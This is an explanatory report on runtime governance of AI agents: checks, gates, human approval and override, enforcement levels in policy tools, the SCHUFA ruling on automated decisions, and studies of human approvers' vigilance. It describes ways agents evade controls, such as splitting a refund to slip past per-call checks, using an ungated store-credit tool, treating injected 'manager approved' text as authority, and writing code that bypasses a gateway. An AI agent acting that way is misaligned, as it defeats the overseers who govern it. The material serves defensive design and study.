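# Checks, authority to act and human override in the runtime governance of AI systems

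## What are a check, the authority to act on it, and a human override?

Runtime governance means controlling what an AI system does while it is working, as distinct from testing and configuring it before release. It matters most for agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out a series of actions to complete a task. OpenAI's *A business leader's guide to working with agents* lists the parts of an agent as a model that decides what to do next, tools, and guardrails that limit the agent. An agent reaches outside systems through tool calls, each of which is a single request, such as to run a command or issue a refund. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* distinguishes tools that fetch data from tools that change something, and counts other agents as tools.

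Before release, developers can test the model, write rules into its prompt (the instructions it reads before it starts), and decide which tools it gets. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, argue that these measures are not enough. An agent may take different steps on different runs of the same task, sometimes a handful and sometimes thousands, so testers have no single behaviour to verify. Harm can also come from the order of the steps. Reading a customer database is harmless on its own, and so is sending an email, but sending an email after reading the database may leak customer data. A permission list that allows both actions also allows the harmful sequence, and a prompt only makes that sequence less likely.

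A check is a test of a proposed or completed action. It returns a finding, such as pass, fail or a probability of violation, but does not itself stop or change the action. Kaptein and colleagues call such a check a policy and define it as a deterministic function that takes the agent's identity, the steps so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organization, and returns the probability of a violation. To stop a refund with a 0.8 probability of violation, someone has to decide that 0.8 is too high, and some software must be able to hold the payment.

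Authority to act is the right and the technical power to turn a finding into an action, such as releasing, blocking or stopping. The right can exist without the power, as when a fraud analyst's job includes stopping payments but the analyst has no button to do it. A forgotten script with a master password has the technical power to act but no right to use it.

An approver is the person, rule or model that can release a held action. Escalation means passing a decision to a person or team with more authority, information or time. An override is a person's decision that replaces the outcome the system had reached or was about to reach. It is easy to confuse with approval. A supervisor who sends through an action the system has blocked is overriding the system. If a rule holds an action until she agrees, her agreement is an approval, because the system has worked as planned.

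### A $250 refund

A shop runs an AI support agent that may issue refunds of up to $100 on its own, and wants a person to look at anything larger. (Gourab Basu, head of engineering at the software company meshIQ, uses nearly the same rule in Help Net Security's *What happens when AI agent governance is missing at scale*.) A customer writes that their headphones arrived broken and asks for $250 back.

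In the simplest build, a single component, the language model, reads the message, has the $100 rule in its prompt, and holds the credentials for the payment service. If the model follows the rule, it writes to a supervisor and waits. Otherwise, it sends the tool call and the service pays, because the service receives only a valid request from a known caller. *Faramesh* (2026), a design for a control layer, includes refunds among the actions that agents propose and execute in one step.

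Nothing in this build would catch a mistake, and afterwards the shop would be missing $250 and have only whatever explanation the model produced. The model may misread the rule, or it may treat the words "a manager has already approved this" in a customer's message as an approval. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, count this among the basic difficulties of the field, because an agent has to learn from the text it reads, yet text should not gain authority merely by entering the agent's context. Some developers add a step in which the agent reviews its own plan. Kaptein and colleagues object that this step runs under the agent's own authority, so nobody can audit or update it separately, and an agent that writes code could in principle write code that bypasses it.

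With the roles apart, the same refund goes like this:

1. The agent proposes a tool call: refund $250 on this order. It has no payment credentials of its own.
2. A gate, which is software sitting between the agent and the payment service, catches the call and holds it.
3. The check compares $250 with the $100 limit and returns its finding, "over the limit".
4. The shop's rule for that finding tells the gate to keep holding the refund and ask a supervisor. This is an escalation.
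5. The supervisor looks at the order and the photographs of the headphones. She approves, refuses, or passes the case to the finance team.
6. The gate releases that exact call or cancels it. The system stores a decision record covering the proposal, the finding, the decision and the payment, and who or what was behind each.

A person asked to approve an action may never answer. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) therefore gives an approval request three possible results (approved, rejected, timeout) and lets the organization choose whether a timeout ends the action or leaves it on hold.

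Suppose a fraud check flags an $80 refund to a regular customer and the gate blocks it. If the supervisor knows the customer and pays the refund anyway, that is an override. The flag was a false positive, which is a flag on a harmless action.

This build can also fail. The agent could send three refunds of $100, $100 and $50, and a check that looks at one call at a time would pass all three. Each refund would be a false negative, a harmful action that a check lets through. The agent may also have another route to the money, such as a store-credit tool that nobody put behind the gate. *Mandato* (2026), a design for a proxy between agents and their tools, closes such routes by having the tool servers accept connections only from the proxy.

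The action carried out can also differ from the one approved. Suppose the supervisor agrees to a payment, but the payment service fails to confirm it. The agent tries again, and the customer is paid twice, receiving $500 in total. Zhou and Zhang discuss retries of this kind, and approvals withdrawn while the action is still queued. One system in their survey ties the user's approval to a description of the exact operation, and a custodian that holds the credentials carries out only the matching operation. This doesn't help if a supervisor with sixty requests waiting approves one without opening the order.

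### Where the separation comes from

The idea is half a century older than these agents. In 1975, Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* listed eight design principles for protecting data, and Levchenko (2017), in *Principles*, was still showing the list to computer security students. One is separation of privilege, the principle that a lock that needs two keys is more secure than a lock that needs one. If different people or programs keep the keys, one accident or one dishonest keyholder is not enough to open the lock. Saltzer and Schroeder's examples are the bank deposit box and the nuclear weapon that fires only if two people give the correct command. Their glossary also defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access, which makes room for human judgment about whether the access is needed. The supervisor's step in the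 refund is much like a prescript.

Separation of duty is a related idea from bookkeeping that David Clark and David Wilson brought into computer security in 1987. A business divides the parts of a transaction among different people. One employee orders the goods, another records their arrival and a third authorizes payment, so paying a false invoice requires collusion. *ContextNest* (2026) applies the rule to the documents that agents rely on. In its governed mode, nobody can publish a version they wrote, even if they are a reviewer. The system enforces this in its programming interface, so a faulty or tampered user interface cannot bypass it.

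A third precursor, OASIS's *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), is a standard for writing access rules that separates deciding on a request from enforcing the decision. When someone asks for a patient's file, for example, the policy enforcement point, which is the software in front of the file, passes the request to the policy decision point. The decision point collects the relevant facts about the person, the file and the circumstances, evaluates the rules, and returns one of four answers: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate (it could not reach a result) or NotApplicable (no rule covers the request). The enforcement point then opens the file or refuses. A company can write a rule once and apply it to its email, web servers and remote access.

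The older split covers how a decision reaches the place where it takes effect, but it mostly leaves out the person. None of the four answers means "ask someone". The standard does allow for policies that need several people to approve a high-value transaction, but those people enter as facts in the request, and no step in the standard's data flow obtains their consent. The flow also has no way for anyone to reverse a Deny. The standard's "deny-overrides" is a method of combining rules in which a single Deny beats any number of Permits, not a human override.

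Hospitals and disaster services needed a way to override refusals of access. *Extending Access Control Models with Break-glass* (Brucker and Petritsch, 2009) describes the usual method, named after the glass over a fire alarm. A user overrides the refusal on demand, and the system logs what follows in more detail. Organizations generally added this on top of their access control by issuing temporary accounts with stronger rights. Brucker and Petritsch instead built it into the rules as a hierarchy of emergency policies, each looser than the ordinary one, which designated people can switch on. In their example, an emergency permission lets every user read any medical record so that someone can check a patient's medication. They also show how to translate these policies into XACML, which suggests that the standard could already support an override but did not supply one.

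Recent designs for agents tend to keep the enforcement point and the decision point, and add the option of asking a person. In *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (2026), the enforcement point intercepts a tool call, and the decision point can permit it, deny it, ask for approval or alter it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) moves the enforcement point from the resource to the action, because an agent that is allowed to read an account may still not be allowed to move the money in it. Mandato holds the call and shows a person both the call and the clause of the agent's mandate that triggered the question. All of these designs involve the person before the action. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), which deals with robots, goes further and makes human override, recovery and rollback separate stages.

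### Why designers separate the roles, and what it costs

The roles fail in different ways. A check can get the facts wrong, a gate can be in the wrong place or have the wrong setting, and a person can be tired, rushed or away. If the roles are separate, another part has a chance to catch the failure, and people can tell from the record which part to repair. This holds only to the extent that the parts are independent. If the check and the supervisor both rely on the agent's summary of the complaint, one false summary causes both to fail.

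The shop can also change each part separately. For example, it can raise the limit to $150 or replace its fraud check without changing the agent. Basu similarly told Help Net Security that companies using several agent frameworks should keep the same rules and record format across them, and that only the piece that intercepts tool calls has to fit each framework.

Separate parts can also have access to different information. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) examines cases where the model cannot see the facts that make an action a violation. For example, if a customer's five refunds last month are recorded in a database the agent never reads, the agent can't apply a rule about repeat refunds, even if the rule is in its prompt. The paper concludes that policy should be enforced outside the model's reasoning, but it limits this claim to cases where the relevant facts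 are hidden from the model.

Another reason comes from bookkeeping, where nobody approves their own action. If a misreading or a planted instruction led the model to propose the refund, it will probably still be in the model's context when the model reviews the refund. All of this is largely argument from design. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as lessons from experience, when no complete method existed for building a large system without flaws.

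The most obvious drawback is delay, because a refund that took a second now takes as long as the supervisor does. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a legal paper, warns that human oversight can be expensive and can undermine the main attraction of agents, which is that they work alone. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* predicts that sending everything to a person produces rubber-stamp approvals. The $100 limit is a compromise. The shop accepts some wrong refunds below it in return for speed. The case for waiting is stronger when nobody can undo the action, and *Regulating AI Agents* points out that a rollback needs a safe state to go back to.

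Added complexity conflicts with another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, economy of mechanism. Designers should keep protection small and simple, because an error that opens an unwanted path does not show up in normal use. A gate, a queue and a console add more places for such errors. Zhou and Zhang add that a restriction has to keep its meaning as it passes from one component to another. If the agent sends "250" in dollars and the check reads it as cents, the check passes a $250 refund as if it were $2.50.

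Responsibility can also be spread across so many people that nobody acts. The engineer who wrote the check assumes that the supervisor will look, the supervisor assumes that the check has already caught any problem, and the team running the gate assumes that it only carries out other people's decisions. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* (2026) identifies diffuse accountability and authority creep as the two dominant failures in practice. Separating the roles therefore does little good until a company also specifies which team holds each one.

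### An unsettled vocabulary

Writers on this subject use different terms. The check result that means "ask a person" is called "review" in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, "confirm" in Mandato, "PROMPT" in *Agentao* (2026) and "Approve" in *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*. The last term is confusing because a system that returns "Approve" is still waiting for a person's approval.

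Some of the differences go beyond terminology. Agentao's decision function takes a proposed tool call and returns ALLOW, PROMPT or DENY. Kaptein and colleagues' policy function takes a similar input but returns a probability. Agentao's function therefore determines what should happen, while a probability still needs someone to act on it. Zhou and Zhang use "authority" much more broadly than the authority to act on a finding, to cover the whole range of resources and effects open to a user or an agent. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (2026) tries to clarify the terminology by reserving "runtime guardrail" for controls that intervene during execution, as distinct from goals such as accountability.

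The field has several names. "Runtime governance" is common. *A Framework for Execution-Time AI Governance*, one contributor's proposal on the European Commission's Futurium platform, uses "execution-time governance". *Why AI systems need a boundary between reasoning and execution*, a TechTarget guest post by an engineering executive, uses "reasoning-execution boundary".

Much of this writing comes from vendors. Basu's company and AWS both sell to the businesses they advise. Kaptein and Khan list the company Kyvvu as an affiliation, and their paper reports no experiments. Readers can judge a vendor's argument about design on its merits, but its claim that its controls work in practice deserves more suspicion. Official standards don't yet help much. *Deontic Policies for Runtime Governance of Agentic AI Systems* notes that the US standards institute NIST has only recently launched an initiative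 on agents, and that AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, requires companies to prevent unauthorized agent actions but lets them choose how.

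## How does the result of a check become an action?

In the refund example, the check returned "over the limit", and a separate rule turned that finding into a hold. Kaptein and colleagues describe the same two stages mathematically. Their model is purely conceptual, but it helps locate the exact point where a number becomes a decision.

In symbols, their policy function is π(A, P, s*, Σ), with one such function for each policy. The four inputs are:

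- A is the agent, with its registered purpose, owner, risk class and tools. The register also holds a fingerprint of the agent's definition, so that the system can detect changes to it.
- P is the path, or the steps so far in this task, each with its type, input and output.
- s* is the step the agent proposes. It has a type and an input but no output yet.
- Σ is information shared across all the organization's agents, such as which agents have read which kinds of data.

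Many checks need only one or two of these. A permission list uses the agent and the type of step, and a cap on the number of steps uses only the path. A bank that separates its advisers from its traders also needs the shared information, because one agent can pass details of a pending deal to another without either breaking a rule on its own.

Most of the checks in the paper return 0 or 1, but the check for data leaks can also return values in between. When a step would send data outside the organization, this check takes the sensitivity level of the most sensitive data accessed so far and divides it by the highest level on the scale. If an agent has read level 3 data on a scale that ends at 5, an email to a customer scores 0.6 and an internal note scores 0.

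A component called the policy engine runs all the checks and combines their results:

v = 1 − ∏(1 − π)

The symbol ∏ means the engine multiplies the terms for all the checks. Suppose a refund scores 0.2 on a policy against repeat refunds and 0.5 on a policy against false damage claims. It then has a 0.8 chance of respecting the first policy and a 0.5 chance of respecting the second, so the chance that it respects both is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The chance that it violates at least one is v = 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

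This multiplication is exact only if the two violations are independent. People who invent damage may well be the same people who ask for many refunds. The true figure would be 0.5 if the violations overlapped completely and 0.7 if they never occurred together.

A score of 0.6 affects the refund only once the engine feeds it into a decision function, δ, which maps the score v to an intervention. The paper describes three interventions. The engine can pass the step, which then runs as proposed. It can steer, which means pausing the task to add a hint to the agent's context, alert someone or ask for approval. Or it can block, which stops the step, ends the task as a failure and escalates the incident.

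Two shops could run identical checks and still treat our refund differently. A cautious shop that blocks any refund scoring above 0.5 would refuse it, while a relaxed shop that pays any refund scoring below 0.7 would pay it. The authority to act therefore lies in the decision function and with whoever sets its thresholds.

The people who write the checks can still change the outcome. If the relaxed shop adds a third check that returns 0.3 for this refund, the combined score v rises to 1 − 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.72. The shop stops paying, although nobody changed its threshold. Twenty checks that each return only 0.05 give a combined score of 0.64. Kaptein and colleagues list this build-up of low scores as an open problem and say that tools to detect it do not yet exist.

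The paper proposes setting the thresholds from a risk budget. The organization gets as much useful work as it can from its agents while keeping the expected number of completed tasks that violate a policy below a limit, B. Counting useful work rules out blocking everything. Deriving a threshold from B requires scores that are real probabilities, so that about 70% of the steps that score 0.7 turn out to be violations. Testing this takes a large set of past runs that people have labelled as violations or not, which according to the paper is not yet available. The product it describes, from the company Kyvvu, treats its scores as measures of severity instead. A severity of 0.6 does not mean a 60% chance of a violation, and it is unclear what multiplying several severities would mean. For now, people have to set the thresholds by judgement.

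An intervention can also change the next score. One check in the paper returns 1 when a high-risk agent proposes an external action and the path contains no human approval. Once a supervisor approves, the approval becomes a step in the path and the check returns 0. But the check as written accepts an approval anywhere in the path, so a supervisor who approves one email has in effect approved every later email in the same task. To work properly, the check would need each approval to cover one exact operation, like the approvals in Zhou and Zhang's survey.

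### Before or after the action

The decision function can block a step only if the check runs before it, which Kaptein and colleagues call prospective mode. In retrospective mode, the engine reads the logs after the steps are complete. If the shop runs its fraud check overnight on the day's refunds, it can ask for the money back on a false claim and suspend the agent, but it can't stop the payment. A company that uses another firm's agent may be limited to retrospective mode, because some services supply logs but no way to intercept a step.

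Many systems both check requests on arrival and check again later. Gatekeeper is an open-source tool that checks requests to change a Kubernetes cluster, which is a group of machines that run packaged software. It can refuse a bad request on arrival, and, as Rancher's *OPA Gatekeeper* describes, it also audits the cluster periodically. An audit can find problems that existed before the rule against them. Other checks can run before the agent proposes anything. If a policy depends only on who the agent is, such as a requirement that every agent have a documented owner, the engine can apply it when the task starts and turn away an agent that doesn't comply.

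Some designs let the agent skip the check. Under what Kaptein and colleagues call voluntary compliance, the agent itself calls the policy engine, and a bug or a planted instruction may lead it not to. Under enforced compliance, every step must pass through the engine, which sits between the agent and its tools. They hold that only enforced compliance gives verifiable guarantees. They say agents call Kyvvu's engine before each step. This enforces compliance only if the software around the agent makes that call every time and the agent has no other way to act.

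Amazon's cloud division enforces the results of checks in a product that AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) announced on 3 March 2026. A gateway intercepts the traffic between agents and tools and tests each request against rules kept outside the agent's code. An agent that can write and run code may still get around the gateway by contacting a service directly, which Kaptein and colleagues treat as an unsolved problem. They advise withholding code execution from agents in high-risk settings or confining it to a closed environment.

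A check that runs after an action can be harder to evade than one that runs before it. The agent might skip a call that it was supposed to make before paying a refund, but it cannot keep the refund out of the overnight fraud check if the payment service writes the log that the check reads.

The organization also has to decide what happens when a check returns no result. If the policy engine goes down, it can stop all its agents (failing closed) or let them continue without checks (failing open). Kaptein and colleagues argue that the system must fail closed where the law requires the controls, and that timeouts should count as blocks.

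### Enforcement levels

Combining the results of the checks into a single score, v, loses information. The checks for a missing approval and for a breach of the barrier between advisers and traders both return 1 when they find a violation, and either result raises v to 1. A decision function that takes only v as input cannot distinguish the two cases, so it cannot refer the missing approval to a supervisor while blocking the barrier breach.

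Several widely used products avoid this by giving each rule an enforcement level, a setting that determines what happens when a check fails. Depending on the level, the product can record the failure, warn the user, block the action unless someone with permission overrides the block (a soft block), or block it with no override at that point (a hard block).

HashiCorp's *Enforcement Levels* describes what happens when a policy fails in Sentinel, the company's framework for writing policies, or rules, about changes to computer infrastructure. If an "advisory" policy fails, the user sees a warning or the system logs the failure, and the change goes ahead. A "soft mandatory" policy must pass unless someone overrides it, which leaves proof that they knowingly went against a failed policy. A "hard mandatory" policy must pass unless it is removed, so it can still be bypassed by anyone with the right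 to remove it.

In Sentinel, the operator chooses the enforcement level when deploying a policy, and the policy's text does not include it. HashiCorp's example, a policy that restricts software releases to business hours, reads the same whether it produces a warning or stops the release. This lets a company reuse one policy at several levels, but nobody can tell from reading a policy whether it will stop anything.

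Gatekeeper also has three levels, but none is a soft block. Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* describes them for version 3.21: "deny" refuses the request, "dryrun" records the violation without acting on it, and "warn" lets the request through with a message to the user. In the documentation's example of a warning, a user asks the cluster to run software from an unapproved source and sees a warning that the source is not allowed, followed by confirmation that the cluster has created it.

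AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes two settings in AgentCore Policy. The policy engine can be set to ENFORCE or LOG_ONLY, and each policy can be set to ACTIVE or LOG_ONLY. A policy can stop a request only if it is ACTIVE and its engine is set to ENFORCE. In the other three combinations, the system evaluates the policy and logs the result.

| Product | Record only | Warn and continue | Soft block | Hard block |
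|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel | advisory (if it only logs) | advisory | soft mandatory | hard mandatory |
| Gatekeeper | dryrun | warn | none | deny |
| AgentCore Policy | LOG_ONLY | none | none | ACTIVE, in an engine set to ENFORCE |

In the AWS documentation's sample list of policies, a policy in LOG_ONLY mode has the status "ACTIVE" because status and enforcement are separate fields. Someone skimming the list could conclude that the policy is blocking requests when it only logs them.

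The defaults differ too. If nobody sets a level, a Sentinel policy only warns, whereas a Gatekeeper rule refuses requests and a new AgentCore policy is ACTIVE. AgentCore also refuses any request that no policy permits, and a single "forbid" overrides any number of permits. In one AWS example, a policy lets a refund agent pay refunds of less than $500. If that were the only policy, a $250 refund would go through, but a $600 refund would fail because no policy permits it.

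"Block" can mean different things. In the model of Kaptein and colleagues, a block ends the task, whereas a gateway that denies one tool call leaves the agent running, and the agent may try something else.

### From observing to blocking

People who write a new rule rarely know everything it will flag. Kaptein and colleagues recommend first running the rule in a mode that only flags violations, and AWS describes how to do this. A company deploys a filter in LOG_ONLY mode with a plausible threshold, such as 0.7, and collects scores from real traffic for days or weeks. It then compares the scores with examples that people have labelled as harmless or malicious. This lets it calculate the precision (the share of flagged requests that are malicious) and the recall (the share of malicious requests that the filter flags) for each possible threshold. A company without labelled examples can take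 requests with high, low and middle scores and judge them by hand. In the AWS example, the threshold changes from 0.7 to 0.65 when the policy goes live.

AgentCore also counts how often a LOG_ONLY policy would have changed the outcome if it had been active. According to AWS, a steady count of zero means activating the policy will not block current traffic.

Somebody has to use these figures to decide whether to start blocking. Suppose our shop's fraud check flags 50 of 1,000 refunds in two weeks, and staff find that 10 of the 50 are fraudulent. Blocking would have stopped 10 false claims and delayed 40 honest customers. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the shop loses on a false claim and how much it loses by annoying a customer, and the engineer who tuned the check has no special knowledge of either. Yet anyone with permission to switch an AgentCore policy from LOG_ONLY to ACTIVE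 can start blocking refunds within seconds by running one command, whatever their job. A company should therefore name an owner for the switch, who reviews the evidence, decides whether to accept the false positives in return for the fraud prevented, and answers for the result.

The log does not show every effect a new rule could have. AWS tests each LOG_ONLY policy against the active policies but not against other LOG_ONLY policies. If no active policy permits a tool, a new rule forbidding it will show a count of zero because the system already refuses those requests. The rule will have an effect only once someone permits the tool. The log also can't show how agents would respond to the rule's refusals, because the rule hasn't yet refused anything. Kaptein and colleagues warn that restrictions can push agents onto paths that nobody anticipated. For example, an agent that cannot pay a refund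 might issue store credit instead.

Someone should be responsible for loosening a rule's enforcement, as well as for tightening it. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* recommends switching rules from "deny" to "warn" or "dryrun" during work such as a platform upgrade. This is sensible, but the rule then blocks nothing until someone remembers to switch it back. A setting elsewhere can also override the rule's own level. Open Cluster Management's *Open Policy Agent Gatekeeper* describes a system in which a central policy set to "enforce" makes a rule marked "dryrun" deny requests. The developer who wrote "dryrun" may believe the rule is harmless while it is blocking colleagues' work.

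### A score that decides in all but name

A company can also describe a check as advisory but follow its results so consistently that the check in effect determines the outcome. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment.

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, estimates how likely a person is to repay a loan by grouping them with people who have similar characteristics, and it supplies the score to lenders. One lender refused a loan to a woman whom the judgment calls OQ, after SCHUFA had passed on negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that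 its partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so OQ went to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which referred the legal question to the CJEU.

The question turned on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court went through the conditions one at a time:

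1. There has to be a decision. The Court read the word broadly enough to include the calculation of a credit score.
2. The decision has to rest solely on automated processing. Here the Court looked at how SCHUFA produced the score, and nobody disputed that this was automated profiling.
3. The decision has to have a significant effect. The Wiesbaden court had found that a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases, and the CJEU relied on that finding.

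It concluded that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score when making, carrying out or ending a contract.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. People subject to an automated decision have a right to meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score. The bank would have to, but it generally could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

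The Court read Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if no individual invokes it. A scoring company may therefore make a decision covered by the article only if the decision is necessary for a contract between the person and the company, EU or national law authorizes it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

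SCHUFA ran the check and the bank had the authority to act. The Court held that the score can also be a decision if the bank nearly always follows it when deciding whether to lend. The Court judged automation by how SCHUFA made the score, so the score may still fall under Article 22 even if a bank employee signs each refusal. A legal commentary on Mondaq argues that the rules do not apply where a person at the bank really decides, but that this person must actually deliberate.

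Verfassungsblog (2023) pointed out that the court treated the score as a decision because of its finding about how banks used it. The same score could be a decision at a bank that refuses everyone below a cut-off, but only information at a bank that weighs it against income and savings. This is awkward for the company that produces the score, because its legal position depends on a threshold that its customers set.

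### How courts and regulators have applied the judgment

German courts have disagreed about how much a claimant has to prove about a credit score's influence on lenders' decisions. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* reviews the cases. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth presumed that SCHUFA's score determines lenders' decisions unless SCHUFA can show otherwise, because lenders pay for the score and the agency is so central to the credit market. The court awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. The regional court in Leipzig went further and held that an abstract risk of such influence was enough. SCHUFA announced that it would appeal both judgments.

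The higher regional courts have been stricter, dismissing claims that lacked specific proof that the score determined the decision in the claimant's own case. OLG München's *Hinweisbeschluss v. 14.07.2025* (2025), an order by the higher regional court in Munich, states that Article 22 protects people from being subjected to an automated decision, not from the mere creation of a score. Another ruling, listed in the Bavarian database as *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025), contradicts the Leipzig approach by holding that an abstract danger of influence is insufficient. The strict view fits the CJEU's wording better, since the Court tied its answer to what the lender does with the score. But it puts the burden of proof on the applicant, who usually cannot see how the bank reached its decision.

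Germany's Federal Court of Justice may narrow the matter further. Ad Hoc News (2026) reports that at a hearing on 18 June 2026 the judges took the preliminary view that calculating a score is not necessarily automated decision-making, and that full rights to information apply only when it is. The court has scheduled its ruling for 21 October 2026. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, the Wiesbaden court sided with a consumer in November 2025, deciding that SCHUFA had to explain which factors, with what weights, had produced the consumer's score of 85.96%.

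An Austrian case shows more clearly who can be responsible. The country's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), decided a complaint that the privacy organization noyb had brought on a consumer's behalf against the credit agency KSV1870 and an energy supplier. The consumer had applied online for an energy contract. According to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*, the supplier first confirmed the application and then rejected it within about a minute. The authority reconstructed the process and found that no human was involved in the rejection.

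The authority held that both companies had made automated decisions. The supplier could keep its automatic rejection under the exception for contracts, but received a reprimand for telling the consumer too little. KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no legal authorization and no consent, so the authority forbade it to calculate scores from this consumer's data for use in automated decisions unless the consumer consents. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has likewise held that profiling is itself a decision if it decisively guides what a third party does.

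All of this applies beyond credit. DataGuidance's *Hamburg* reports that, on the day of the SCHUFA judgment, Hamburg's data protection commissioner compared credit agencies with AI systems that do preparatory work for decisions. Mike (2026), in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, also sees consequences for other kinds of decision-making. The GDPR's examples include online recruitment, so Article 22 probably covers a tool that ranks job applicants if the employer interviews only the people at the top of the list. The Article covers only decisions that significantly affect a person, so many agent actions fall outside it, such as deleting a test database.

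A company that describes its system as advisory should be able to show how its staff use the advice. PayTechLaw recommends that lenders document the weight of the score against other criteria. It warns that using a low score as a knock-out criterion risks triggering Article 22, and that lenders who want to avoid this must show an overall assessment in which the score has only a supporting role. One simple measure is how often the final outcome differs from the system's finding. If staff refuse 498 of 500 refunds that a fraud score marks for refusal, the score may be determining the outcome in practice. The score may also be accurate, so that careful staff would nearly always agree with it. To tell which is true, the company would have to check how often staff noticed when the score was wrong.

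## Do people catch dangerous actions when asked to approve them?

A company can test whether its approvers notice bad requests by showing them one it knows is bad and recording what they do. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes such a test. Claude Code is Anthropic's programming agent, and it can ask for the user's permission before it runs a command. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

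The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. A classifier, a model that decides whether to allow an action, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the classifier allowed. If Anthropic had stopped every command that either refused, it would have stopped 943, barely more than the classifier alone.

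Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue may explain the drop, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people. Anthropic does not say whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the vendor didn't, the later group may contain more people who clicked quickly from the start.

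Anthropic was testing its own product, and it published the results in the announcement that made the classifier the default. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted it, which probably made them less careful than real users, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The comparison also covers only dangerous commands, so a classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100%. A fair judgement also needs the number of harmless commands that the testers and the classifier each blocked, which Anthropic does not give for this experiment.

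Data from real use avoid the artificial setting but are harder to interpret. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Because most requests are harmless, that alone doesn't prove carelessness. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. But users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Plans come up less often than permission prompts, they describe the work in ordinary language, and rejecting one wastes little effort because the work hasn't started. Any of these could explain the difference, and some users may reject a plan only to improve it.

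Many users also disable some or all of the approval prompts. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were very broad, such as permission to run any Python code, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

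### Fatigue, automation bias and justified trust

Approval fatigue means people pay less attention to requests as they answer more of them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces without looking for evidence against it. A supervisor who sees only two requests a day can still have automation bias if she assumes the agent has already checked the order. Both lead to quick approvals, but so does justified trust in an agent that has become more reliable.

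Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, tried to tell these apart using reviews of code that AI agents had submitted to public software projects. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such submissions, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months in 2025. Between the first tenth of each person's reviews and the last tenth, approvals rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and requests for changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. In the same projects, approval of code written by people fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers did not become more lenient with everyone.

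The number of comments per review also fell, from 1.01 to 0.79. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of habit, reasoning that reviewers who had merely learned to trust the agents would approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. But comments are a poor measure of inspection, because if the code improved, a reviewer who read it just as closely would find less to comment on. The agents were updated during the period, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct measure of code quality. However, approvals rose with the number of reviews a person had done and hardly at all with the date, which is some evidence that better code was not the cause. The study therefore shows that experienced reviewers approve more and comment less, but not that they miss more problems.

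### Rules written in advance

One way to spare people repeated prompts is to let them decide beforehand which actions to allow. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, a preregistered study, meaning that Yan committed to the outcomes and analysis before collecting data. The main sample was 113 US residents who did not work in the software industry. They supervised a simulated assistant through one scripted day of email, travel and errands. The assistant proposed 18 actions, 11 of them necessary for its tasks. The other 7 were overreach, actions nobody had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

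Yan compared three designs:

- 34 people approved or denied every action.
- 44 people used a design in which a model let 8 actions through and referred the other 10 to them, including all 7 cases of overreach.
- 35 people first wrote their own rules. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and accessing private information), they chose "allow", "ask" or "never".

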